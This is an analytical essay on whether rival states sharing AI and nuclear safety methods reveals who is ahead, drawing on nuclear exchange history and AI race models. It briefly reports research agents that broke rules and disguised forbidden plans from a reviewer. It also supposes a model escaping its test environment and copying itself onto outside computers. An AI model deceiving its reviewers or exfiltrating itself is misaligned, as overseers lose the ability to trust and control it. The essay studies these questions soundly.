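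A rival could conclude that Anthropic had AI able to do expert verification work in bulk. This would be hard to fake, because a proof checker accepts only correct proofs, whoever wrote them. A successful check doesn't show how much human help Claude had or how many attempts failed. Although the project was meant to make everyone's software safer, a rival could also conclude that an AI that finds hundreds of unknown bugs in well-tested public code might find some in the rival's own code. A defence ministry may care more about this second conclusion.

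A rival could conclude very little about weapons from Claude's no-crash proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees hold only for 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and within a modelled computing environment. A drone's software could satisfy a guarantee like this and still misidentify a coastguard ship as a warship, because picking the wrong target doesn't crash the program. The proofs also don't show whether any American weapons programme uses the technique.

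Sometimes the description of a method reveals the giver's capability even when the method itself doesn't. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that a team of AI agents wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. It also disclosed that the agents produced about six billion tokens and ran on an unreleased research model roughly as capable as the public Claude Fable 5.1. Mathematicians don't need either fact to use the proof, but both would help a rival estimate what Anthropic has in reserve. The estimate could still be too low, because the company may have had stronger models that it didn't mention.

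### Agents that do safety research

The other case is closer to AI safety in the narrow sense. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents at a time, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and checked how the trained model scored on safety benchmarks. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. 28 experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

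A rival could learn from this that Anthropic's models can run a loop of research, from reading papers to testing an idea, without a person choosing the direction. The loop isn't specific to safety, so a rival would reasonably suspect that similar agents can also work on making models more capable. The agents' cheating also suggests capability. Chen and colleagues caught them breaking the rules in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in eight of those an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, which takes some skill to attempt.

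But it is easy to overestimate the agents from the headline comparison. The researchers had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored ones. In the main experiments, the agents repaired small models, with two to seven billion parameters. All of the faults already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that is harder to judge. Anthropic's system card describes even the later Opus 5.5 as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers.

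All this shows less about a gap between states than it seems to, because Opus 4.8 is a released model and Chen and colleagues published their code. Any laboratory with access to the model could repeat the main experiment. The exception is a smaller study in the same paper, in which the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early, unreleased version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65% with about 2,400 training examples. The finished model scored 72%. Outsiders couldn't have tested the early version themselves, so they learned something from this study about Anthropic's internal process, including how much a small fix could improve this score.

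The rule does only moderately well on these cases. It correctly predicts that neither reveals much about any particular system. But public libraries need safe code whether or not their users have advanced AI, so the rule also predicts that the 123 proofs would reveal almost nothing, and they revealed a good deal about Claude. The rule leaves out what it took to make the method. A method that only a very capable AI could have produced is evidence of that AI, even if the method is useful to everybody. For example, if the giver offered a proof covering all of the recipient's own flight software, finished in a week, the recipient would first ask what had written it.

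### What safety institutes should share

Governments have faced a milder version of this problem when sharing information with partners. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies. Leading AI companies in both countries give these institutes information that other institutes lack. The network consists of partners, so rivals would get the shared information mainly through leaks.

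Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A competing state that obtained model weights or other important secrets could catch up faster. Evaluation methods are sensitive because testing for a dangerous ability often requires a technique for drawing it out of the model, and a malicious user could apply the same technique. Leaked results can steer a competitor towards research it wouldn't otherwise have thought promising. Thurnherr also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate safety research from capability research, because making a system safer tends to make it more reliable.

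The proposal sorts information by whether it is proprietary and whether a leak would advance capabilities or threaten national security.

- "No Brainers", which the institutes should share by default, include standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute, and testing software such as the British institute's Inspect.
- The "Gray Area", for case-by-case decisions, includes detailed evaluation methods, early research results, capability forecasts, and evaluation results for models that are already on the market.
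- "High Trust" information covers test results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, company secrets such as model weights, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. The institutes should keep these from the network for now, though they might share some with a close ally.

This fits the rule well, because the shareable items are general and the ones to hold back concern particular models. Thurnherr, however, designed the scheme around leaked capabilities and company secrets, not what a rival could infer about the gap. An item's category also depends on timing, since the same test result is "High Trust" the day before a model's release and "Gray Area" the day after, when anyone can try the model.

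Thurnherr worries that a capability forecast could tempt a criminal to steal a model. The concern with a rival state is different, because a forecast of what the giver's next models will be able to do almost directly reveals how far ahead the giver expects to be. A giver that is concerned about revealing this should put such forecasts in the most restricted group.

### The case for general methods

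Someone who favours sharing could accept everything so far and reply that it counts only against careless sharing. Nobody needs to send test data from a strait or a probe for a secret model. A published proof technique or a textbook on run-time monitors reveals almost nothing about a particular weapon.

Most general safety methods reveal little about the giver's capability. The Pentagon evidently believes this, since it has put a long guidebook on testing autonomous systems online for anyone to read. Bucknall and colleagues likewise rate some fields of safety research as less risky than others for rivals to work on together.

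But a general method can still be useful only to an advanced state. For example, a technique for checking whether thousands of AI agents that supervise one another have begun to collude would not be tied to any particular system, but a state that runs a dozen agents would have little reason to develop it. Conversely, the full maintenance manual for a drone from 2015 is very specific but reveals almost nothing about the giver's present lead.

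Recipients also tend to need specific help before a general method is of much use to them. If the recipient's engineers read that a monitor should check the drone's position often enough, they will ask how often that is. The answer depends on how fast the drone flies and how many false alarms its operators will tolerate. If they ask for a worked example, the best one the giver's engineers know is their own drone. The giver's engineers could invent an example, but it would have no flight record to support it, and the recipient would have to test the numbers itself.

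## What did rivals learn from each other in nuclear and AI safety exchanges?

American officials found several times that helping a rival make its nuclear weapons safer could reveal American capabilities, because the rival often needed more than the general idea of a safety device.

Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases in which the United States shared, or considered sharing, nuclear safety technology: with the Soviet Union (1961–1963), China (1990–1999), Pakistan (1998–2003) and Russia (1994–2007). Ding argues that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides' specialists trusted each other. A country can share a simple device by explaining the idea, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together, because much of what they know isn't written down. They can hardly do that without showing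 each other something secret.

Ding wanted to explain why some transfers succeed and others fail. The four cases contain a good deal about who learned what, but less about what anyone concluded about the nuclear balance.

### A lock simple enough for a speech

In the early 1960s the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some with allied forces. President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for these weapons in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech. The subject came up with Soviet scientists in 1963 at a meeting of Pugwash, an informal network of scientists working to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

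The method worked because early PALs were little more than combination locks. A Soviet engineer who heard that a weapon could be kept inert until someone entered the right number could design such a lock without seeing an American one. Later versions would have been much harder to explain in a speech because they took longer codes, disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and sat deep inside the warhead.

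Soviet leaders learned that American officials worried about somebody firing a weapon without orders and had taken steps to prevent it. They may have been glad to hear that West German pilots couldn't use American bombs on their own. They learned almost nothing about the gap in nuclear strength, because Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric had already announced in October 1961 that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, and Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had.

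This is the most encouraging of the four cases for sharing safety methods, but it was also the easiest. It is unclear how much the explanation helped, since Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to keep nuclear weapons under central control.

### China asks for the locks

Ding's Chinese case starts in 1990, but Chinese scientists had asked for PALs some years earlier. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that in 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and by his own account he told them very little, but he did carry home their request for help with PALs.

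The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. This looks like a weak excuse. The treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to build them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

When the subject returned in the 1990s, according to Ding, American officials feared that teaching China about PALs would teach it about the locks on American weapons. That fear had little to do with revealing who was ahead. China already knew that the United States had more experience, because the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests by 1992, while China had carried out 46 when it stopped in 1996, on the latest count that Hecker cites.

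Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to include weapon safety in an official exchange with China. After visiting China's weapons laboratories in October 1994, he recommended the subject to the Department of Energy as one of four areas for early cooperation, because the Chinese had expressed particular interest in it. The State Department limited the exchange to nonproliferation and safeguards, the measurement and accounting used to detect missing nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the exchange. Hecker recalls that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

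The part of the exchange that survived, on safeguarding nuclear material, went fairly well. Chinese specialists had been training at American laboratories since 1984, and those who made long visits later formed the foundation of China's safeguards system. In June 1998 the two countries spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material. Weighing plutonium and guarding a storeroom are done in much the same way in any country, so China could learn little about American warheads from the American instruments.

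A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs. The committee began in 1998 by investigating satellite launches, then widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its best evidence came from a man who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with detailed information on the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. According to the public version of the committee's report, the CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him. If so, Beijing may have wanted to show Washington how much it knew about American warheads, and it did so outside any safety exchange.

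Hecker rejects the belief that China's programme succeeded mainly through theft. He ran one of the laboratories under suspicion, so he has a stake in the matter. But the committee's central charge was espionage, which is different from inferring something from a safety method the other side has shared. The laboratory exchange collapsed anyway. The scandal was on the front page of The New York Times, so the Chinese had no reason to read the halt as a sign of an American breakthrough.

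Strategic competition has derailed official engagement, according to the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), but contacts continued outside government. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises joint technical work that Stanford University ran with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, largely on keeping nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists. NTI held a further unofficial meeting near Beijing in July 2026.

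### What the visitors took home

The best-documented learning in the Chinese case ran the other way, from the would-be recipient to the would-be giver.

Agnew walked through the tunnels at Lop Nur, told his hosts that he was interested in geology, and took home a couple of pieces of drilled rock for Los Alamos to analyse. The laboratory wanted the rock because American analysts estimated the size of Chinese explosions from the tremors they caused, and the same bomb shakes some kinds of ground harder than others. A common rule of thumb is that the magnitude of the tremor equals *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(*Y*), where *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons and *a* depends on the site. If analysts get *a* wrong by 0.3, their estimate of the yield is wrong by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so they could mistake a 100-kiloton test for one of 40 or 250 kilotons. Whether Agnew's samples changed any estimate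 isn't public, but measurements of this kind bear directly on a rival's capability.

Five Americans visited Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories in June 1990. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew only two of them, John and Adele Hopkins, to be full members of the Los Alamos weapons programme. The other three worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis, but their hosts still let them in. This is consistent with the account of the Chinese arms-control scholar Wu Riqiang, who writes that China knew the exchanges gave the United States intelligence.

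Hecker attributes China's decision to allow the visits to Deng Xiaoping's policy of opening the country to the world and learning from foreign science. China may also have had another motive, since a state with a small arsenal is safer if a stronger state believes that its weapons work. In that case, China, the less advanced side, was deliberately using the visits to signal its capability.

Talking about safety was an especially good way to learn about a rival's weak points. In a May 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos concluded that Chinese designers had put reliability first and left safety mostly to careful handling. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that a warhead produces no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive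 explosives that make such an accident unlikely. A rival could use these conclusions to offer help or to plan an attack. The Los Alamos group also thought Russia might by then have helped China with permissive action links (PALs), which lock a weapon against unauthorized use. If so, the American refusal to share PALs had protected the details of American locks but had not kept China from getting locks elsewhere.

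However, visitors mostly see what their hosts choose to show them. Hecker says the October 1994 trip gave the Americans far more insight than they had been given before. The Chinese told them they wanted to carry out a few more tests to make their warheads safer. On 7 October, the week the Americans were at the main weapons laboratory in Mianyang, China exploded a device at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge. According to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated the principles of a new generation of warheads that later allowed China to put several on one missile. The hosts' explanation was partly true, because a test in July 1996 did involve the less sensitive explosives. But a guest who believed the remaining tests were all about safety would have misjudged what China was developing.

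The Chinese got less in return. In 1994 they asked to see the Nevada Test Site, to match the 1990 American visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

### Pakistan wanted only the concept

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. In Ding's account, the Americans asked for details of the Pakistani designs, while the Pakistanis wanted only the general concept of a permissive action link (PAL) so that they could build their own.

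Both positions made sense. A modern lock has to interrupt the right circuit in a particular weapon, and an engineer can't identify that circuit without seeing the weapon. But whoever fits the lock learns where it is and what it cuts off, and could leave a hidden way to trigger it. Pakistani generals had to consider that the Americans might one day want to disable Pakistan's weapons, or might inadvertently reveal something about them to India. Pakistan could safely accept the general concept, but it had been public for more than 35 years, so the Americans had little left to give. Pakistani officials later said that they had developed their own coded locks.

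The trouble came from information about the recipient's weapons. The drone monitor could cause a similar problem. If the giver's engineers ask how fast the recipient's drones turn so they can set the monitor's limits, the recipient may suspect that the offer is a way to collect that information.

Pakistan wasn't competing with the United States, so the case doesn't show how a competitor reacts to news of a lead. India was the rival whose reaction mattered. It might have taken American locks on Pakistani weapons as a sign that Pakistan could now safely keep those weapons assembled and ready, but Ding's case concerns the dealings between Washington and Islamabad.

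### Negative guidance

American and French scientists found a way of helping that did not require the giver to describe its own weapons. In 1989 Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton University, revealed in the magazine Foreign Policy that the United States had been secretly assisting France's nuclear programme since the early 1970s. American law strictly limited what the scientists could tell a foreign country about warhead design. They used negative guidance, telling the French only whether their own design was on the right track. A session went roughly like this:

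1. The French scientists described a design they were considering, or a problem they were stuck on.
2. The Americans compared it with what they knew from their own weapons and tests, without describing either.
3. They indicated whether the French approach was promising or a waste of time.
4. The French went home, changed the design and came back with another.

Suppose a recipient has eight candidate designs for a drone monitor, only one of which works, and each takes six months to build and test. If its engineers try them one at a time in random order, they will build an average of 4.5 monitors to find the one that works, which takes 27 months. If the giver's engineers review sketches of all eight and reject the seven that don't work, the recipient builds one monitor in six months, saving an average of 21 months without receiving any code.

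In exchange, the recipient shows the giver all eight designs. The recipient also learns about the giver, because nobody can confidently reject seven designs without having tried them or understood why they fail. A quick answer suggests that the giver passed this point long ago. So does an awkward silence, if the Americans have answered every other question and suddenly can't discuss one. Many small answers together can also reveal a lot. Twenty yes-or-no answers can in principle identify one possibility among about a million (2²⁰), though real answers are vaguer and scientists seldom know which questions would divide the possibilities in half.

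The White House disputed Ullman's suggestion that the help was illegal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, it said the cooperation was based on a 1961 agreement, and that a 1985 amendment allowed the two countries to exchange certain classified information about the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities. It called the relationship confidential but not covert, since both governments knew all about it.

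Negative guidance hides the giver's designs, but it isn't limited to safety. According to Ullman, the French also received help in making their warheads smaller and better. As an ally, France could also show the Americans unfinished work more easily than Pakistan could have.

### Russia after 1994

Ding reports that American scientists later used negative guidance with Russian scientists too. By then the two sides knew each other well. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the US government feared for the safety of the former Soviet warheads and nuclear material, and American laboratories such as Los Alamos began working directly with their Russian counterparts. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement creating the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, under which their specialists worked on protecting nuclear warheads from accidents and theft.

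One product was TOBOS, a system for monitoring warheads. Designing such a system requires knowing what it may be attached to, which changes are routine and which should set off an alarm, and how quickly guards can respond, so general advice about sensors would not have been enough. These details are all sensitive for the country that owns the warheads. Ding treats the Russian case as evidence that rivals can share complex safety technology once their scientists trust one another.

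Hecker's memories of China support this by contrast. The Los Alamos representatives who helped plan the Chinese programme complained to him that government agencies would control it so tightly that it would look nothing like the Russian one. He says the laboratory then lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists. RAND also concludes from the history of PALs that past contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

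With only four cases, though, it is hard to separate the effect of trust from the other ways Russia was different. A collapsing superpower with thousands of warheads gave Washington a far more urgent reason to help than China did. Russia was also America's equal in warhead design, so American experts had fewer secrets that the Russians had not already discovered. Both countries were also reducing their arsenals. We would learn more about military AI from a case in which rivals who trusted each other shared something complex while still racing, but Ding did not find one.

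### Did anyone race differently?

Sharing safety methods can make a race more dangerous through what it reveals only if a rival learns something new about who is ahead and changes how much risk it takes as a result. The nuclear cases contain no clear example of this. The Soviet Union already knew it was behind in 1962, as did China in the 1990s. Pakistan was not in the race, and Russia was roughly level. Washington did learn new things about China, but nothing in Hecker's account suggests that it changed the pace of its weapons work or skipped any safety measure as a result.

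The cases document well the fear on both sides of exposing weak points, and the use of exchanges to gather intelligence. This is partly because the records come from security officers, who wrote memos about espionage, and weapons designers, who wrote trip reports about what they saw. Nobody had the job of recording whether the other side tested its next warhead less carefully after a meeting, and Chinese and Soviet archives on such matters are mostly closed. Officials also allowed only the sharing they had judged harmless, so offers that would have revealed a great deal about the gap between the rivals were probably never made.

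The nuclear record is weak evidence that sharing safety methods won't affect an AI race. Nuclear rivals could already follow each other's progress from outside, partly because seismometers can detect underground tests thousands of kilometres away, so they learned little more from an offer to share weapon locks. Military AI is harder to observe, so a rival can learn more from an offer.

### The talks on AI

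When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology and the Chinese about American restrictions on it. Nothing suggests that either side told the other much about its systems. Trump and Xi did not agree to resume the talks until May 2026, after the release of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng prepared the next step at a 20 September meeting at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

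Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments announced the incident channel and the dialogue in separate statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue. Both governments said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, a modest aim that needn't involve any technical detail.

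In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come in public to a plan for sharing assurance methods. How much the exchange would reveal about each side's capability depends on whether officials share general advice or tests written for particular unreleased models.

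American officials were openly discussing the gap in the same period, so Beijing hardly needs a safety method to learn that Washington thinks it is ahead. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on human involvement in military decisions, Bessent said that this had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead and that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. The Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that Monday.

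It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November, as planned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Former American officials such as Jeannette Chu see the chance to learn about China's progress as a reason to hold the talks. The nuclear history partly supports this, since Agnew and Hecker learned things that satellites could not have shown them. But they were weapons scientists who had walked through tunnels and laboratories, and officials at a conference table will see much less. The Chinese side, which knew in 1990 what work some of its visitors did, will also be trying to learn about American progress. And if the Americans hope to learn from the talks, Beijing has a reason to send people who know little.

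The incident channel might reveal more than the dialogue. Suppose the United States warned China that a model had broken out of its test environment and was copying itself onto outside computers. The warning would help China protect its networks, but it would also reveal that an American laboratory had a model able to do this. A government that wanted to hide such a model would be tempted to say nothing, or to wait until the press reported the incident.

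Whether the other side could notice the omission depends on rules that the two governments have not published. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If both governments had promised to report every escape from a test environment, a year without alerts would mean either that there had been no escapes or that someone had broken the promise. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each government would learn almost nothing about the other country's models from a year without alerts.

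## Does knowing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

In models of technology races, knowing who is ahead makes some races more dangerous. Competitors take more risk when they discover that they are nearly level, and usually take less when they discover that they are far apart. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much each competitor would mind losing and how likely a small lead is to win the race.

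The worry comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that a journal published in 2016. It modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Armstrong and his colleagues expected fiercer rivalry to make the race more dangerous, and it did, but they were surprised that better information did too.

### The rules of the race

Each competitor has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A competitor with capability 1.2 that chooses safety 0.6 has a score of 0.6, and if it wins there is a 40% chance of disaster.

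A competitor's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a competitor doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a competitor would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

Enmity can come from hatred, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it is also high when the prize is so large that losing would endanger a state's security. Two bitter rivals racing to build a slightly better fighter jet would have low enmity in this sense, because coming second would do them little harm.

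Each competitor's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Giving up all safety adds one point to a competitor's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with giving up safety. If μ is 0.2, a competitor that gives up all safety beats any that gives up none. If μ is 10, the more capable competitor usually wins, and giving up safety adds little.

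### What each competitor does with its information

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium at three levels of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no competitor could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

With no information, a competitor doesn't even know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Two such competitors choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s*. But the half of races it would have won anyway are now slightly less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(2*e*), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

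When information is private, each competitor knows only its own capability. A strong one will probably win anyway, so it has a lot to lose from an unsafe system. A weak one seldom wins, so it has little to lose by being reckless. In equilibrium, a competitor with capability *x* chooses safety *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. The stronger competitor always wins, so a very unsafe winner appears only when both are weak.

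With public information, the leader can base its choice of safety on the gap. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the laggard has to accept a safety of just under *s* minus the gap, which is also its expected payoff if it wins. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. The two payoffs are equal when the gap is *e* × *s*, so the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is gap/*e*, again up to 1.

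In a race with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, a leader with capability 1.2 and private information chooses safety 0.6, whatever its rival's capability, and the disaster risk is 40%. If both sides learn both capabilities, the leader's choice depends on the gap between them. With a rival at 1.0, the gap is 0.2, so the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%. With a rival at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, so the leader raises its safety to 0.8 and the risk halves to 20%.

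When a leader would have chosen less than full safety under private information, disclosure makes the race more dangerous if the laggard's capability exceeds a certain fraction of the leader's. That threshold is one-half at *e* = 1 and two-thirds at *e* = 0.5.

### Averaging over many races

Nobody knows in advance how close a race will be, so Armstrong and colleagues average the disaster risk over all possible capabilities. For two competitors, their formula for private information reduces to (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) if μ is at least 1 + *e*, and to 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) otherwise. Their formula for public information reduces to *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) if μ is at least *e*.

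| μ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a government can't choose it. A navy that has flown its own drones for years knows how good they are. For an offer of safety methods, the useful comparison is between private and public information, and which of the two is safer varies from row to row.

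At μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the race is safer when capabilities are public. When μ is low, most competitors are weak, and a weak competitor takes large risks if it doesn't know its rival's capability. When capabilities are public, a lead of only 0.5 is enough for total safety.

Public information becomes more dangerous than private information as μ grows. Under private information, the winner can be reckless only if both competitors are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². Under public information, they need only be close in capability, and the chance of that falls roughly as 1/μ. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 at *e* = 1 therefore cuts the private risk to a quarter but the public risk only to a little over half.

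Openness never helps at full enmity. With μ = 2, the average winner under private information has capability 1.33 and chooses safety 0.67. The average gap between the teams is also 0.67, so the risk would be the same under public information if the leader could turn all of its lead into safety. But safety is capped at 1, so any lead beyond that adds no safety.

A crowded race strengthens the case for secrecy. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two competitors to five raises the public risk from 12.0% to 26.5%, because one of them is likely to be close behind the leader. The private risk falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the strongest of five competitors is rarely weak.

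Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more of what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it to themselves otherwise. But they also recommend sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity, and acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. An offer of safety methods could both reveal the giver's capability and reduce enmity. Suppose the offer makes private information public when μ = 2 and enmity is 1. If nothing else changed, the risk would rise from 33.3% to 41.7%. If the offer also lowered enmity to about 0.76, the risk would return to 33.3%, and any further drop in enmity would leave both sides safer than before the offer. It is unclear whether one offer could reduce enmity between two great powers that much.

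### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

The model assumes that the higher score always wins, even if it is higher by a hair. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a contest success function, a formula that turns a lead in performance into a probability of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Performance here is capability minus safety, as before, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0, both sides are equally likely to win. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

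When decisiveness is low, even competitors who know they are exactly level choose high safety. If either gives up 0.01 of safety, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01 × *m*/4. Balancing this gain against the lower safety of a win, as before, gives an equilibrium safety of 2/(*m* × *e*), capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, level competitors choose full safety as long as *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.11 at *m* = 20. So public information leads to a dangerous race to the bottom only when small leads count for a lot.

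Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Private information was riskier than public information until *m* reached about 6, and above that public information was riskier. The average gap between two competitors at μ = 1.44 is 0.48. If both choose the same level of safety, a competitor with that lead wins about 95% of the time at *m* = 6. Public information was therefore riskier only when a typical leader was almost certain to beat a rival that chose the same level of safety.

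As luck starts to affect the outcome, risk falls faster under public information than under private information, because the competitors' scores are closer together. In the earlier race between competitors at 1.2 and 1.0, public information leaves both with a score of 1.0, so if the higher score always wins, the tiniest cut in safety can change the winner. With some luck involved, a tiny cut gains almost nothing, and both can be careful again. Under private information the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, and a little luck barely changes either side's chances.

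The article also gives a condition for public information to be riskier than private information when decisiveness is unlimited, but the condition appears to contain a misprint. It is printed as μ > ((1 + *e*)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*). Comparing the two-competitor formulas gives a square instead of the cube, μ > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*), which applies only if μ is at least 1 + *e*. At μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the printed threshold is 3, so public information should be safer, but the risk is 41.7% with public information and 33.3% with private. The corrected threshold is 1.67, so public information is riskier in more races than the printed condition implies.

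Even with the correction, the hazard does not persist in the simulated example, where μ = 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. The extra danger from openness appears at around *m* = 6, then fades almost to nothing as *m* keeps rising. When decisiveness is unlimited, the private and public risks are both about 49.5%. The extra danger lasts only if μ is larger, as in the race with μ = 2.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum that a race carries no information hazard unless it is highly decisive. They expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end or when a new weapon is a variation on an old one.

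Military AI is hard to place in the model. A slightly better target-recognition system is a variation on an old one, so a small lead probably decides who fields it first, but the prize is small and enmity in the model's sense is low. Disclosure is dangerous only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. That is most likely near the end of a race for something that would transform the military balance, when both sides know what they have to build.

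Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for drones, since the navy with the worse drones will fly them too. In the race with μ = 2, full enmity and unlimited decisiveness, two competitors with no information chose total safety when only the winner could cause a disaster. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each chooses only 0.5, and the disaster risk rises from 0% to 50%, because each side bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In their simulations at high enmity, the risk also rose under private and public information as the loser's safety counted for more.

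### The frustrated laggard

So far, a larger known gap between competitors has always meant a safer race, but this no longer holds if a laggard can win with an inferior system.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between two states over many rounds. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In each round, a state may move up a level. It can wait or field the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also field a less powerful version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is safe. In one numerical example, a state's most powerful version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for the better-understood version.

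A laggard at level 1 has only the version with an 11% risk of disaster. Suppose that fielding it also gives a 3% chance of victory, and that the laggard expects to lose if it waits. Victory is better than losing by the enmity, *e*, and disaster is worse than losing by 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0.9, fielding the system is worth 0.03 × 0.9 − 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.016 more than waiting, so the laggard takes the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, the difference is −0.04, so it waits.

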